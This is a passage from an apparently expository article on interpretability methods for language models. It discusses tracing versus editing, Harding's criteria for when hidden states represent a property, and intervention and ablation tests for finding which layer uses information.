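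They suggest that tracing shows where a fact passes through the model on a given prompt, while editing shows where a change to the weights can override it. Because each layer adds to the previous hidden state, an edit in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. A successful edit at layer 6 therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there. The study covered two older decoder-only models and short English statements, so tracing might be a better guide to editing in other settings.

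### What would show that a layer uses a property

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three criteria that a set of hidden states should meet before researchers say that it represents a property:

- **Information:** the hidden states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform its task.
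- **Misrepresentation:** the hidden states can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

A probe addresses only the first criterion. To test whether the model uses the information, Harding proposes an intervention that ablates it. The last criterion matters because representations should help explain a model's errors as well as its successes. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the hidden state to mark the word as a noun should correct the classification. This test also helps distinguish the model's mistakes from the probe's, since the change should not improve the model's output if only the probe mislabelled the word.

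Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. Several layers could meet all of them, so concluding that the model uses a property specifically at the peak layer requires more evidence.

Suppose a probe for concreteness performs best at layer 12. To show that the model uses this information there, a researcher would have to edit concreteness at that layer and produce a matching change in the output, such as raising the probability of continuations that suit abstract nouns. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect, nor should edits to correlated properties such as word frequency. With each edit scaled to the length of the vectors at its layer, the effect should be larger at layer 12 than elsewhere by more than the measurement error.

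If the intervention does nothing, the researcher needs evidence that it could have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a steering experiment that failed this check. Steering hidden states at the position where the model gives its answer should have changed the answer if the method worked, but none of 400 answers changed, so the steering results were inconclusive. Replacing whole hidden states at layer 20 greatly changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. A layer can therefore affect the next few words without affecting the result a researcher cares about.

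Even a large effect doesn't show which layer uses the property. Suppose layer 4 adds concreteness to the hidden state and only layer 10 uses it. Removing it after any layer from 4 to 9 will do equal damage, because it no longer reaches layer 10, so a peak among these layers would be noise. To find the layer that uses the property, the researcher could remove it only from the input to one layer's attention and feed-forward steps, while leaving it in the vector that continues to later layers. If layers 10 and 14 both use the property and either is enough, removing it from one alone may change nothing, so the researcher would also have to test layers in combination.
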